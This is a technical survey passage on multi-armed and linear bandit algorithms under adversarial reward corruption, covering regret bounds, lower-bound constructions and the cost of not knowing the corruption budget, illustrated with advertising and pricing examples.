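The probability q cancels, so an arm that the learner rarely tries is no easier to misrepresent than one it tries often. Gupta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the shift is at most 2C/N plus ordinary sampling error, even if the adversary adapts to earlier rounds.

A strong adversary can use its whole budget C on the n rounds in which a given arm is pulled, which moves that arm's average by C/n. With C = 1,000 and N = 100,000 rounds, a weak adversary moves every arm's average by about 0.01, while a strong one can move the average of an arm pulled in a tenth of the rounds by 0.1. If an arm is pulled in only 1% of the rounds, the budget covers all 1,000 pulls, and the strong adversary can choose every reward the learner sees from that arm.

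To detect a gap Δ despite a corruption budget of C, the learner needs about C/Δ rounds in total against a weak adversary, but about C/Δ pulls of each of the K arms against a strong one. The learner loses up to Δ per round, so these rounds contribute regret of about C against the weak adversary and about KC against the strong one.

The smaller figure requires choosing arms randomly, because a weak adversary can predict the choices of a fixed rule. The widened-interval algorithm goes through the arms in a fixed order, so it does no better against weak adversaries than against strong ones.

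For a known budget C, Gupta and colleagues sketch a randomised elimination algorithm that uses the dilution. It works in epochs with progressively finer error tolerances. An epoch with tolerance τ needs about C/τ rounds to keep the effect of corruption below τ. The learner fills the extra rounds with the current leading arm, whose shortfall is by then of order τ. These rounds add about C/τ × τ = C to the regret per epoch, and the number of epochs adds at most a logarithmic factor. So Ω(C) is tight, up to logarithms, for a learner who knows C and faces a weak adversary.

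Many algorithms for adversarial rewards choose arms at random and estimate each arm's reward by dividing the observed reward by the probability p of choosing that arm. This makes the estimates correct on average, but a strong adversary can exploit it. Di and Gu (2026) explain in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* that a weak adversary's corruption is not magnified on average, because the large weight 1/p applies only with probability p, whereas a strong adversary can wait until a rarely chosen arm comes up. If p is 1%, one unit of corruption then moves the estimate by 100.

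Their own algorithm, published in October 2026, avoids this amplification by limiting the weights. It handles linear bandits whose uncorrupted rewards may change arbitrarily from round to round. For K separate arms and a known budget, its regret is Õ(√(KT) + KC), so the KC term is of the right order even without fixed reward distributions. Di and Gu credit Yang and colleagues with a similar 2020 bound for K arms.

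### From KC to C when the budget is unknown

For a weak adversary and a learner who does not know C, the upper bound took several years to come down to order C. Lykouris and colleagues began by running about log T copies of an elimination algorithm in parallel. In each round, the learner picks copy ℓ with probability about 2^−ℓ. A copy that the learner picks with probability about 1/C receives only about one unit of corruption on average, so its eliminations are reliable, and the learner also applies them to all the copies it picks more often.

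The reliable copy needs about K/Δ² rounds of its own to test K arms, which takes KC/Δ² rounds of the game. During that time, a faster copy that the adversary has misled may play the same bad arm nearly every time. This adds KC/Δ to the regret for each arm, so the corruption term becomes KC·Σ_a 1/Δ(a), with further logarithms. For ten advertisements with nine gaps of 0.1 and C = 1,000, this term is 900,000 clicks before the logarithms. The guarantee is vacuous over a million views, since a platform that chooses a wrong advertisement every time loses only 100,000 clicks.

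Gupta and colleagues reduced the term to KC, or 10,000 clicks, with an algorithm called BARBAR. It divides the game into epochs of increasing length and uses only the previous epoch's data to estimate the gaps. An arm with estimated gap Δ̂ gets about 1/Δ̂² pulls, up to logarithms, at random times within the epoch. BARBAR never permanently drops an arm, so the best arm can recover after an epoch in which corruption distorts its estimated gap.

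The factor K remained because the adversary could influence the length of the epochs. Gupta and colleagues gave an example in which one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the others always give 0. Without corruption, nearly all pulls soon go to the good arm. The adversary waits for an epoch of about C rounds and reports zero for the good arm throughout. All the arms then look equally good, so BARBAR schedules on the order of C pulls for each of them in the next epoch, which is about K times as long. The learner spends on the order of (K − 1)C rounds of that epoch on the bad arms. Gupta and colleagues proved a lower bound of only Ω(C) and left the gap between C and KC open.

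Liu, Li and Li (2021), in *Cooperative Stochastic Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions*, closed this gap by fixing the epoch lengths in advance. Their algorithm is for several learners who share data, but with a single learner its regret is O(C) + Õ(K/Δ) with high probability.

Hu and Chen also use fixed epoch lengths, and their version shows most clearly why this helps. In *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025), each epoch is between 4 and 14/3 times as long as the previous one, and the arm that looked best gets all the rounds that the other arms do not need. To make an arm with gap Δ look best, a weak adversary must use about ΔN units of corruption in an epoch of N rounds. This can add at most Δ × (14/3)N to the learner's regret in the next epoch, a constant times the corruption used. In BARBAR, the next epoch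 could have about KN rounds.

Hu and Chen present their result as the answer to the open question, although Liu, Li and Li had answered it four years earlier. Hu and Chen's improvement is in the clean-case term, which falls from K·log²T/Δ to Σ_a log²T/Δ(a). If one of nine inferior arms has a gap of 0.01 and the other eight have gaps of 0.2, the factor multiplying log²T falls from 1,000 to 140. *Multi-Agent Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (Ghaffari, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also removes the factor K for a single learner.

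A different route leads to order C without any epochs. Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, a paper they later extended to corrupted rewards, study an algorithm that chooses arms at random and gives less weight to those with larger estimated losses. Let G be the expected clean-reward regret and R the regret on corrupted rewards. The two differ by at most 2C, so G ≤ R + 2C. Write w_t(a) for the probability of choosing arm a in round t. Up to smaller terms, the algorithm guarantees

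R ≤ c·Σ_t Σ_a √(w_t(a)/t)

for a constant c, where the inner sum runs over the inferior arms. Each summand c·√(w_t(a)/t) is at most half of Δ(a)·w_t(a) + c²/(Δ(a)·t). Adding up the first parts gives G/2, because G is the expected sum of Δ(a)·w_t(a). Adding up the second parts gives about half of c²·Σ_a log T/Δ(a). Hence G ≤ G/2 + ½c²·Σ_a log T/Δ(a) + 2C, and therefore

G ≤ c²·Σ_a log T/Δ(a) + 4C.

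The bound has no term that multiplies C by the number of arms. When regret is measured on the corrupted rewards, the same method gives a bound that grows only as √C. The proof assumes a single best arm, though Zimmert and Seldin believe this condition is unnecessary. The proof does not carry over to strong adversaries, because the guarantee for R requires the rewards to be fixed before the learner draws an arm.

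This algorithm must solve a small optimisation problem in every round, and later work has looked for a simpler algorithm that keeps log T instead of log²T. Liu, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits*, analyse a method called SAMBA, which updates its probabilities with a few additions and multiplications. They prove regret of order K·log T/Δ + C/Δ and call it asymptotically optimal, which is true only if the gap Δ is treated as a constant. With Δ = 0.1, the corruption term is 10C, as large as BARBAR's KC for ten arms. The learner must also know something about the gap in advance to choose a small enough step size.

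## The cost of not knowing the budget

The widened-interval algorithm of the previous section takes the corruption budget C as an input, but a platform that faces click fraud rarely knows C. When C is unknown, a learner that does well on clean data can lose a constant amount per round to a strong adversary once the adversary's budget is about as large as the learner's regret on clean data. Against a weak adversary, a randomised learner can do nearly as well without knowing C as with it, although a small gap remains in at least one problem.

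### A budget the size of the clean-case regret

Bogunovic and colleagues prove the result for strong adversaries by a replay with two arms and no noise. In environment 1, arm A pays 1/4 and arm B pays 1/8. In environment 2, A still pays 1/4 but B pays 3/8. Take any algorithm whose clean-case regret is at most R with probability at least 1 − δ, where R is at most T/16. With the same probability, the following holds:

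1. In environment 1, without corruption, each pull of B loses 1/8. The algorithm therefore pulls B at most 8R times.
2. In environment 2, the adversary reports 1/8 whenever the algorithm pulls B. Each such report changes the reward by 1/4.
3. The algorithm now sees exactly what it would see in environment 1, so it again pulls B at most 8R times. The adversary uses at most 8R × 1/4 = 2R units.
4. The algorithm pulls A in at least T − 8R ≥ T/2 rounds and loses 1/8 in each, so its regret is at least T/16.

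With T = 1,000,000 and R = 1,000, the algorithm pulls B at most 8,000 times, so a corruption budget of C = 2,000 is enough. The algorithm pulls A at least 992,000 times and loses at least 124,000, compared with 125,000 for always choosing the wrong arm.

The adversary needs an even smaller budget if it aims to cause less regret. Suppose B is worse than A by Δ in environment 1 and better by η in environment 2. The adversary then falsifies at most R/Δ rewards by Δ + η each, which takes at most R(1 + η/Δ) units. With η = Δ/10, the budget is 1.1R, and the regret still grows in proportion to T, though about a tenth as fast.

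An algorithm can't avoid this problem by estimating the corruption budget C from its data, because the data match those of an uncorrupted environment in which A is better. Greater efficiency on clean data doesn't help either, since it only reduces the corruption needed for the replay.

The theorem implies that an algorithm whose regret stays below T/16 against a corruption budget of C must have regret above C/2 when there is no corruption. A learner who knows C accepts this regret deliberately by continuing to try arms that look inferior, while one who does not know C has to decide how much regret to accept without knowing whether there is any corruption.

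*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) extends the argument to d actions with separate rewards. In the first environment, one action has reward 1/4 and the other d − 1 have reward 1/8. If the expected regret without corruption is at most R, the learner makes at most 8R inferior choices on average, so at least one inferior action is chosen at most 8R/(d − 1) times on average. By Markov's inequality, the learner takes this action fewer than 16R/(d − 1) times with probability at least one half. The second environment raises this action's reward to 3/8. The adversary hides the change by lowering the reward by 1/4 on each pull, so a budget of 4R/(d − 1) is enough for 16R/(d − 1) pulls.

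With eleven actions and a regret of R = 1,000 in the clean case, the adversary needs a budget of 400 units. With probability at least one half, the learner then takes the best action fewer than 1,600 times and loses nearly 125,000. More actions make the learner more vulnerable because the adversary can pick the one the learner tries least. Protection against a budget C with K actions therefore requires a clean-case regret of order KC, which agrees with the KC bound for known budgets.

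### Which exponents can go together

Wang and colleagues use the theorem to constrain the form of regret bounds. Suppose an algorithm that does not know C has regret of order T^α + C^β for every C, with α between 1/2 and 1. Its regret is of order T^α when C = 0, so by the theorem some budget of order T^α forces regret of order T. At this budget the bound equals T^α + T^(αβ), up to constants. The bound can hold only if αβ ≥ 1, so β ≥ 1/α.

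The same substitution works for a bound of the form T^α·C^β, where C is taken to be 1 if there is no corruption. At C = T^α the bound is T^(α + αβ), which must be at least T, so β ≥ 1/α − 1.

| Clean-case regret | Its size for T = 1,000,000 | Smallest corruption term in a sum | Smallest product bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| √T | 1,000 | C² | C·√T |
| T^(2/3) | 10,000 | C^(3/2) | √C·T^(2/3) |
| T^(3/4) | 31,623 | C^(4/3) | C^(1/3)·T^(3/4) |

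In every row, the bounds become vacuous when C reaches the number in the second column. A learner with ten times the clean-case regret can withstand a budget ten times as large. If the clean-case regret is only a power of log T, the adversary also needs a budget of at most a power of log T. A bound of the form polylog(T) + C^β is therefore impossible for any fixed β.

Phased elimination attains the regret bound in the first row. Bogunovic and colleagues developed it for linear bandits, and Wang and colleagues refined it for K separate arms, where its regret is Õ(√(KT) + KC²). The algorithm runs in phases that double in length, and in each phase it widens its confidence intervals to allow for an assumed amount of corruption. This allowance starts at a cap of order √T/K and later halves each phase, so that it is roughly the number of rounds left divided by the length of the current phase.

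As long as the allowance exceeds C, the best arm is safe. Suppose the adversary first gets it dropped in a phase of L rounds. Each surviving arm has had at least about L/K pulls in that phase, and C units of corruption can distort their average by at most KC/L. Some arm within about KC/L of the best one therefore survives. The allowance has fallen to C by then, which means that only about C·L rounds remain. The extra loss is at most of order

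(KC/L) × (C·L) = KC².

Further eliminations in later phases add smaller errors of the same kind, and their sum does not change the order.

Bogunovic and colleagues tested their version of phased elimination in simulations with 50 actions, 40,000 rounds and a budget of 150. They started the attack in the first phase whose allowance was below the budget. The algorithm's average final regret was similar to that of LinUCB and Thompson sampling, two standard algorithms with no protection against corruption. But in the worst two of ten runs, the regret of the standard algorithms kept growing linearly, while that of phased elimination levelled off.

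### Guessing the budget

The loss does not have to rise steadily as C goes from zero to √T, despite the C² term. He et al. take an algorithm designed for a known budget and run it with a guess C̄ in place of the budget. If the true budget is at most C̄, the regret is Õ(d√T + dC̄), where d is now the number of features that describe an action. If the true budget is larger, they can prove only the trivial bound of order T. With C̄ = √T, the regret stays at Õ(d√T) for every budget up to √T.

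Bogunovic and colleagues had left open whether a learner with regret of √T without corruption must have higher regret when C lies between T^(1/4) and √T. This result shows that it need not when the number of features is fixed. With a million rounds and C = 500, the C² term is 250,000, while the tuned algorithm's bound is of order 1,000 times d, up to logarithms.

The widened-interval algorithm also works for K separate arms, in the version whose bound does not depend on the gaps. Tuned to C̄ = √(T/K), it has regret Õ(√(KT)) for every budget up to √(T/K), where the bound for phased elimination reaches T. Above that budget the tuned algorithm's guarantee no longer holds, but the bound for phased elimination is trivial there too, so the tuned algorithm's guarantee is at least as good at every budget, up to logarithms. C² is therefore the smallest power of C that can appear in a bound of the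 form √T + C^β, but it does not describe the unavoidable loss at each budget.

A learner that doesn't know the corruption budget can do little better than guess it. He et al. point out that the learner can choose the regret R it will accept in the clean case and tune their algorithm to a budget of C̄ = R/d, and that no algorithm with clean-case regret R can withstand budgets much beyond that order.

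Wang and colleagues also state two product bounds, √(KC)·T^(2/3) and KC·√T, for a master algorithm that chooses among copies tuned to budgets of 2, 4, 8 and so on. These rates are less certain, because the lemma behind them gives KC·√T for the master algorithm to which the theorem assigns √(KC)·T^(2/3), and a later remark lists different exponents. The derivation also does not address an adversary who sees which copy the master has drawn. Even if both bounds are correct, a well-chosen guess at the budget matches them up to logarithmic factors.

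Suppose the platform from the earlier example, whose two advertisements have click rates of 30% and 20%, guesses a corruption budget of C̄ = 1,000. It uses the widened intervals with a permitted failure probability of 1%. On clean data, it shows each advertisement about 37,000 times before it drops B, the one with the lower click rate, and loses about 3,700 clicks. It would have lost about 790 if it had assumed no corruption.

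A strong adversary with a larger budget can report no click whenever A appears and a click whenever B appears. This uses an average of 0.3 units for each showing of A and 0.8 for each showing of B. After about 2,440 showings of each, the platform drops A. The adversary has used about 2,700 units and can stop, because the platform never tries A again. The platform shows B for the remaining 995,000 views and loses about 99,500 clicks.

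In some problems, the learner gets the missing information without deliberate exploration. Bogunovic and colleagues study a contextual bandit in which random perturbations change the features of every action in every round. The perturbations are large enough that the actions the learner takes cover all directions of the feature space. A greedy algorithm, which always takes the action that currently looks best, then has regret of order (√(dT) + C·log T)/λ, up to logarithmic factors in the first term, where λ measures how varied the features are. The algorithm does not need C as an input, and the bound holds against a strong adversary. The replay argument fails here because every reward carries information about all the actions, so the adversary cannot save budget by corrupting only the rewards of an action that the learner rarely takes. If the features hardly vary, λ is close to zero and the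 bound is vacuous.

### Adapting to a weak adversary

In the two-arm example, a weak adversary that does not know when the learner will pull B has to lower B's reward in every round. At 1/4 per round, this takes 250,000 units over a million rounds instead of 2,000. But a weak adversary can predict the choices of a deterministic learner, so against one it also needs only 2R. Any learner that adapts to an unknown budget with little extra regret must therefore randomise.

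The parallel copies used by Lykouris and colleagues, described in the previous section, already adapt in this way. The learner doesn't need to know which copy is slow enough to be reliable, because any copy slower than a reliable one is also reliable. But their bound multiplies the clean-case regret by C, which later bandit algorithms avoid.

Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, obtain a sum instead of a product in a much wider class of problems. They run several base algorithms, each tuned for a different corruption level θ, and sample one of them in every round. A higher θ makes a base algorithm more robust to corruption but worse on clean data. The learner aims to do about as well as the base algorithm whose θ fits best.

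They adapt regret balancing, which generally divides the rounds among the base algorithms so that the losses their guarantees permit stay comparable. It rejects a base algorithm whose rewards fall further behind than its guarantee allows. This comparison makes sense only if the adversary cannot tell which base algorithm is running, because a strong adversary could corrupt the rewards of one and leave the others alone.

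In episodic reinforcement learning with finitely many states, the result is a regret of

Õ(min(√T, 1/Δ) + C),

where T is the number of episodes, Δ is the gap between the best and second-best policies, and factors that depend on the size of the problem are left out. The learner does not know C, and the adversary may corrupt transitions as well as rewards. Some earlier algorithms for this problem had a C² term, which made their guarantees vacuous from C = √T onwards. Others gave meaningful bounds for larger budgets, but in those C multiplied a power of T.

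The method requires each base algorithm, when given a level θ, to keep its regret through round t below a known function of t and θ as long as the total corruption so far is at most θ. Once the corruption exceeds θ, the algorithm may perform arbitrarily badly. Algorithms for known budgets usually meet this condition, sometimes after small changes. Wei and colleagues also assume that one policy is the best in every context that occurs. The base algorithms run in different rounds and so face different contexts, but under this assumption they can all be compared with the same policy.

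When the budget is unknown, the guarantees for the weighted algorithm of He and colleagues depend heavily on the order of moves. The algorithm run alone and tuned to √T has no useful guarantee against a strong adversary whose budget exceeds √T, and the lower bound shows that this is nearly unavoidable. Wei and colleagues' method, with the weighted algorithm as its base, has regret Õ(d√T + dC) against a weak adversary for every C, the same order as if the budget were known.

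### The price of checking

In some problems, not knowing C hurts the learner even when the adversary is weak. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (Castiglioni and Stradi, 2026) studies a seller who posts a price p in each round to a buyer with valuation v. The buyer accepts if p is at most v, and the seller sees only whether a sale took place. The seller loses v − p if the price is too low, and v if it is too high and there is no sale. The adversary may falsify the feedback in C rounds.

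If all buyers have the same valuation, an earlier algorithm that is given the corruption budget C has regret of order C + log T. For algorithms that are not given C, the best earlier bound that holds with high probability is of order C + log² T. Castiglioni and Stradi prove that the second logarithm is necessary, since no algorithm that isn't given C, randomised or not, can keep its regret within O(C) + o(log² T) with probability at least 1 − 1/T for every C. For a million rounds, log T is about 14 and log² T is about 191.

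The proof compares a clean environment in which the valuation is 1/2 with a corrupted one in which it is 1. Prices up to 1/2 lead to a sale in both, so the seller can tell them apart only by posting higher prices. In the clean environment, each such price loses a sale worth 1/2. If the regret there is o(log² T), the seller can post only o(log² T) of them.

Divide the game into intervals, each k times as long as the one before, for a constant k. About log T/log k of them fit into T rounds, so there is at least one in which, with probability about one half or more, the seller makes only o(log T) tests. Let this interval run from round s + 1 to round ks. In the corrupted environment, the adversary attacks the first s rounds and another s rounds drawn at random from the interval, so C = 2s. In each attacked round, it reports what a buyer with valuation 1/2 would have done.

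If the random rounds include every test in the interval, the seller sees what it would see in the clean environment. It keeps its price at 1/2 or below in nearly all of the interval's (k − 1)s rounds and loses at least 1/2 in each. For large enough k, the total loss exceeds whatever multiple of C the guarantee allows.

The adversary succeeds only by chance, but the guarantee may fail with probability at most one in a million. Take s = 1,000 and k = 9, so that C = 2,000 and the interval has 8,000 rounds. The adversary attacks an eighth of them. If the seller makes two tests, both fall in attacked rounds with probability about 1/64, and the seller then loses about 4,000, or 2C. A bound of C plus a small term would therefore fail in about 1.6% of runs, far more than the guarantee permits. To bring the probability below one in a million, the seller needs seven tests in this interval. In general,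 it needs about log T tests in each of about log T intervals, and each test costs 1/2 when the valuation is 1/2.

The result does not require an adversary that reacts to the seller, because the adversary chooses all the attacked rounds before the game begins. In the proof, the guarantee fails with probability about 1/(2√T), or 0.05% for a million rounds, so the result does not rule out a guarantee that holds with probability 99%. The argument also does not apply to a seller who knows C, because that seller can behave differently in the two environments even if the feedback is the same.

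Castiglioni and Stradi give an algorithm that tests its estimates at the rate the lower bound requires. Once it has an estimate of the valuation, it occasionally posts a slightly higher price. If that price sells, the estimate was too low or the feedback was false, so the algorithm discards its evidence and starts collecting again. For a repeated buyer whose estimate does not change, the probability of a test falls roughly as log(T/δ)/n after n rounds, where δ is the allowed failure probability. Over T rounds, this gives about log T·log(T/δ) tests. If valuations depend linearly on d known features, the regret is of order Cd + d² log T + d·log T·log(T/δ), which matches the lower bound in its dependence on C and T.

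When C is unknown, this algorithm requires the adversary to decide whether to attack a round before the seller draws the price. An adversary who saw the price first could attack only the rounds that test a high price. A seller whose regret is R without corruption runs at most 2R of these tests when the valuation is 1/2, so an adversary with a budget of 2R could make a valuation of 1 look like 1/2 for the entire game. The argument is the same as in the two-arm replay, with high prices in place of the neglected arm.

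Contextual search has the same yes-or-no feedback but no such penalty. The learner guesses a valuation that depends linearly on d features, learns whether the guess was too high, and loses 1 whenever the guess is off by more than ε. Castiglioni and Stradi describe earlier algorithms for this problem with regret O(C + d·log(1/ε)). They keep a density over the possible parameters and guess near its median. After each answer, they multiply the density by 3/2 on the side the answer favors and by 1/2 on the other side, leaving a narrow band around the guess unchanged.

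The rule does not involve C. If a guess is wrong by more than ε and the answer is honest, the density near the true parameter grows by a factor of 3/2. A false answer can at worst halve it. The total mass stays at 1, and the region near the true parameter starts with a mass of order ε^d. The number n of honestly answered wrong guesses therefore satisfies, roughly,

(3/2)^n · (1/2)^C · ε^d ≤ 1,

which gives n ≤ 1.7C + 2.5d·log(1/ε). Nothing in this calculation depends on when the adversary moves, so it holds against a strong adversary too.

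A guess slightly above the true valuation loses the sale in pricing but carries no penalty in search, so the search algorithm can keep testing its estimate throughout the game. An adversary who wants to maintain an error must therefore keep falsifying answers, at least one for every 1.7 honest ones.

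## What optimal clean-case regret costs under corruption

Exp3 keeps corrupted-reward regret near √(KT) for every budget C, but its guarantee is no better without corruption. For two advertisements with a gap of 0.1 and a million views, √(KT) is about 1,414 clicks, ten times what a good algorithm loses on clean data.

One algorithm can have both guarantees on average over many runs. But if its clean-case regret is of order log T/Δ, it always has some risk of losing an amount of order C in a single run, and this risk does not vanish as T grows. The adversary in this section is weak. A strong one can do far more damage to such an algorithm, by the replay argument in the previous section.

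### An interval with hardly any tries

Lykouris and colleagues prove a lower bound for two arms that applies to any algorithm whose pseudo-regret is at most c·log T/Δ on every clean problem, for some constant c. For any such algorithm and any exponents 0 < ε < ε′ < 1, some adversary with a budget C between T^ε and T^ε′ causes corrupted-reward regret of order C with at least constant probability. This holds even if the learner knows that the budget is either zero or exactly C.

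The proof depends on how rarely such an algorithm tries the worse arm. Suppose that visitors click on B half the time and on A a third of the time, so Δ = 1/6. Over a million clean views, the algorithm shows A of order log T/Δ² times, say 276 times on average. The views from 1,000 to 729,000 can be split into six intervals, each ending at three times its starting point (1,000 to 3,000, 3,000 to 9,000, and so on). At least one interval contains 46 or fewer showings of A on average. In a longer game the algorithm shows A more often, but the number of intervals grows in the same proportion, so this bound of 46 does not grow with T.

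Suppose this quiet interval runs from 9,000 to 27,000, and set C = 9,000. The adversary works in a different environment, where A's honest click rate is 2/3 and A is the better advertisement. It deletes half of all clicks on A for the first C views, then stops. This uses at most one unit of corruption per view, so the total never exceeds C.

Up to view 9,000, the platform gets the same feedback it would get if A had a click rate of 1/3. After that the feedback is uncorrupted, but the platform can discover the change only by showing A, which it now does very rarely. If those few showings bring in as few clicks as before, it keeps showing B.

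In such a run, the regret against always showing A has three parts:

- In views 1 to C, the reported clicks favor B by Δ per view, so the platform gains about ΔC = 1,500 clicks on A.
- In views C to 3C, A is better by Δ and the platform hardly shows it. This loses about 2ΔC = 3,000 clicks.
- After view 3C, A is still better, so the platform can at best stop losing.

The total regret is about ΔC, or 1,500 clicks, and is positive because the quiet interval is twice as long as everything before it. Since the clicks are random, the proof assumes a gain of at most 1.1ΔC in the first part, a loss of at least 1.9ΔC minus a constant in the second, and a lucky gain of at most log T in the third. The total is therefore at least 0.8ΔC minus the constant and log T, which is of order C because the proof holds Δ fixed.

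We still have to bound the probability of such a run. In the clean environment, the platform shows A at most 92 times in the quiet interval with probability at least one half, by Markov's inequality. Each click or non-click is at most twice as likely under one click rate as under the other, so after the reversal the platform shows A at most 92 times with probability at least ½·2^−92. This bound does not depend on T, which is enough for the theorem, but it is only about 10^−28.

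The factor of two assumes that every showing is as misleading as possible. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0.231 per showing, averages over the outcomes instead. Using it gives a probability of at least about five in a million that the platform shows A at most 460 times in the 18,000 views. Even so, the guaranteed loss is negligible for a campaign of this length, and the theorem is useful mainly for understanding how regret scales in very long games. Particular algorithms can lose much more. Successive Elimination would normally drop A before view 9,000 and never show it again, which loses more than 160,000 clicks.

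Lykouris and colleagues nearly match the lower bound when the learner knows that the budget is either zero or C. Their method uses only two of the parallel copies described earlier, a fast one and one that the learner picks with probability 1/C. For two arms, the regret is of order log T/Δ on clean data and C/Δ under corruption, up to logarithmic factors.

### How much extra regret removes the risk

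The argument comes from Auer and Chiang, who used it in 2016 for learners that face either uncorrupted rewards throughout or adversarial rewards throughout. In Lykouris and colleagues' version, it is enough to set both exponents above 1/2, say to 0.6 and 0.9, and treat the whole reward sequence as adversarial. An algorithm with clean-case regret of order log T/Δ then has regret of at least order T^0.6 with constant probability, whereas variants of Exp3 have regret near √T with high probability on any sequence.

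Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, summarise Auer and Chiang's result as showing that no algorithm can have optimal high-probability guarantees for both stochastic and adversarial rewards, so the learner has to accept extra logarithmic factors. They study a learner who compares arms in pairs, and they expect the impossibility to extend to that problem.

A second theorem by Lykouris and colleagues shows that allowing a small extra factor in clean-case regret does not prevent large regret under corruption. It covers algorithms with clean-case regret of order log^(1+α) T/Δ, for any α below 1. The quiet interval now contains on the order of log^α T tries instead of a constant number, and the probability of a misleading run falls to exp(−O(log^α T)). Because α is below 1, this probability falls more slowly than any negative power of T. The loss in such a run is still of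 order C, which is at least T^ε, so probability times loss is at least of order T^(ε−δ) for every δ > 0.

This second bound applies to the expected positive part of the regret, E[max(Reg, 0)], which counts runs with negative regret as zero. A high-probability regret bound also implies a bound on this quantity if the failure probability is small enough.

The argument fails at α = 1 because, with about log T tries in every interval, the probability of a misleading run can be as small as a power of 1/T, so the product need not grow. The pricing problem in the previous section had the same threshold, where the seller needed about log T tests in each of about log T intervals. For moderate T, this much testing removes the advantage over Exp3. With a million views and Δ = 0.1, log² T/Δ is about 1,909 clicks, which is more than √(KT).

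### Why average regret can grow only as √C

Lykouris and colleagues suggested that pseudo-regret might allow better guarantees. They sketched an algorithm with a parameter a < 1/2. Up to logarithmic factors, its pseudo-regret is of order C when the corruption budget C is at most T^a, and of order T^(a+1/2) when C is larger. With a = 1/4 and T = 1,000,000 rounds, T^(a+1/2) is about 31,600.

Zimmert and Seldin's algorithm, described earlier, does much better. Its pseudo-regret is at most of order √(KT), and their 2021 analysis of corrupted rewards gives a bound that grows only as the square root of C.

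The square root comes from the calculation that gave the clean-reward bound for this algorithm. As before, R is the regret on corrupted rewards and G the expected regret on clean rewards. Write L = Σ_a log T/Δ(a) for the clean-case rate. The earlier calculation bounded R by G/2 + c²L/2 for a constant c. Weighting the two parts differently gives, for any λ between 0 and 1,

R ≤ λG/2 + c²L/(2λ).

Since G ≤ R + 2C, this implies

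R ≤ 2λC + c²L/λ.

For C up to order L, setting λ = 1 gives a bound of order L. For larger C, the best choice is λ proportional to √(L/C). Together,

R = O(L + √(C·L)).

Corruption therefore increases regret by at most a constant factor until C exceeds the clean-case regret. For the advertisements with a gap of 0.1 and C = 10,000, √(C·L) is about 1,175 clicks, ignoring constants.

This is consistent with every learner losing C/2 on clean rewards, because G can exceed R by up to 2C. Saha and Gaillard use this gap to explain why their own bound, which is on regret measured with clean feedback, is linear in C while Zimmert and Seldin's is not.

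But the theorem about the quiet interval also counts corrupted rewards, so there must be another reason it is compatible with the √C bound. Pseudo-regret averages over runs, so negative regret in one run can cancel positive regret in another. In the example, the platform begins with a gain of 1,500 clicks. If it detects the reversal at once, it keeps the gain and its regret is −1,500. If it detects the reversal only after view 27,000, its regret is +1,500. When both outcomes are equally likely, the average is zero.

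More generally, if the platform shows B for the first C views and N more times afterwards, its pseudo-regret against A is Δ·(E[N] − C). With C = 9,000 and Δ = 1/6, a bound of L + √(C·L) allows an average N of about 14,700, again ignoring constants. The platform can therefore have a small fixed probability of showing B for another 18,000 views and stay well within this limit. Expected realised regret would differ little here, because A is almost certain to be the best arm in hindsight and runs with negative regret still offset those with positive regret.

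For two arms, the possible guarantees are as follows, up to logarithms in the last row:

| Rewards counted | Kind of guarantee | Clean-case regret | Regret under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | average | any | at least C/2 |
| corrupted | average | log T/Δ | at most order log T/Δ + √(C·log T/Δ) |
| corrupted | high probability | log T/Δ | at least order C for some budgets |
| corrupted | high probability | √T | order √T for every C |

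Square-root bounds of this kind also exist for reinforcement learning. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi, 2026) proves an expected regret bound of order U + √(U·C) on the corrupted losses, where U is the clean-case bound. The learner does not know the transition probabilities, and the adversary can falsify only the losses. If the learner sees only the losses along its own path, U is of order H²S⁴A·log² T/Δ, where Δ is now the smallest gap between the best action and any other in the same state.

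These bounds can be very large even in tiny problems. With two steps, three states, two actions, Δ = 0.1 and a million episodes, U is about 1.2 million, ignoring constant factors, while the largest possible regret is 2 million. Li and colleagues also prove a worst-case bound of order √T for the same algorithm, which again includes factors that depend on the size of the problem.

### A small gap when information is cheap

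The √(C/Δ) term in the regret is unavoidable, even on average. In Zhao and Tan's two-action construction, described earlier, the adversary shrinks the gap to 1/(4√n) for n rounds, which forces regret of order min(√T, √(C/Δ)). When the budget covers all T rounds, the remaining gap is of order 1/√T.

For two arms, Zimmert and Seldin's bound is therefore optimal up to a factor of √(log T) when C is at least of order log T/Δ and T is large enough that √T is not the smaller limit.

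Zhao and Tan were mainly interested in linear bandits, where one action can reveal information about others, so the clean-case regret can be far below log T/Δ. The optimal rate is c*·log T, where c* measures the smallest regret a learner can incur while gathering enough information to tell every inferior action from the best one.

The example has three actions with mean losses Δ/2, −Δ/2 and 1/2, and the learner does not know which of the first two has the lower loss. Their mean losses are always opposites, so playing the better one gives as much information about the pair as playing the worse one. Only ruling out the third action requires playing a suboptimal action. Its mean loss is (1 + Δ)/2 higher than the best action's, and the learner needs to try it about 8·log T/(1 + Δ)² times, which gives c* = 4/(1 + Δ). With Δ = 0.01 and a million rounds, c*·log T is about 55, while log T/Δ is about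 1,380.

One might hope that cheap information would reduce the corruption term in the same way, from √(C/Δ) to √(c*·C). It does not. The adversary leaves the third action alone and shrinks the difference between the other two. Every policy then has regret of at least

(1/16)·min(√T, √(C/Δ))

in one of the two environments, provided that C ≥ 1/Δ and T ≥ 1/Δ². As Δ falls, √(C/Δ) grows without limit while c* stays below 4. Cheap information is of no use to the learner because n observations are too few to detect a gap of 1/(4√n), even if they are all free.

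The dependence on C and Δ is close to optimal. For K actions with d features each and a unique best action, Zhao and Tan give an algorithm with regret of order

c*·log K·log T + √(C·d·log K)·Δ^(−129/256),

plus a term that depends on neither T nor C. The exponent 129/256 exceeds 1/2 by 1/256. For Δ = 0.01, this extra 1/256 makes the bound less than 2% larger. The algorithm also keeps its regret at order √(dT·log K) when the losses are entirely adversarial.

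### An action set on which the square root fails

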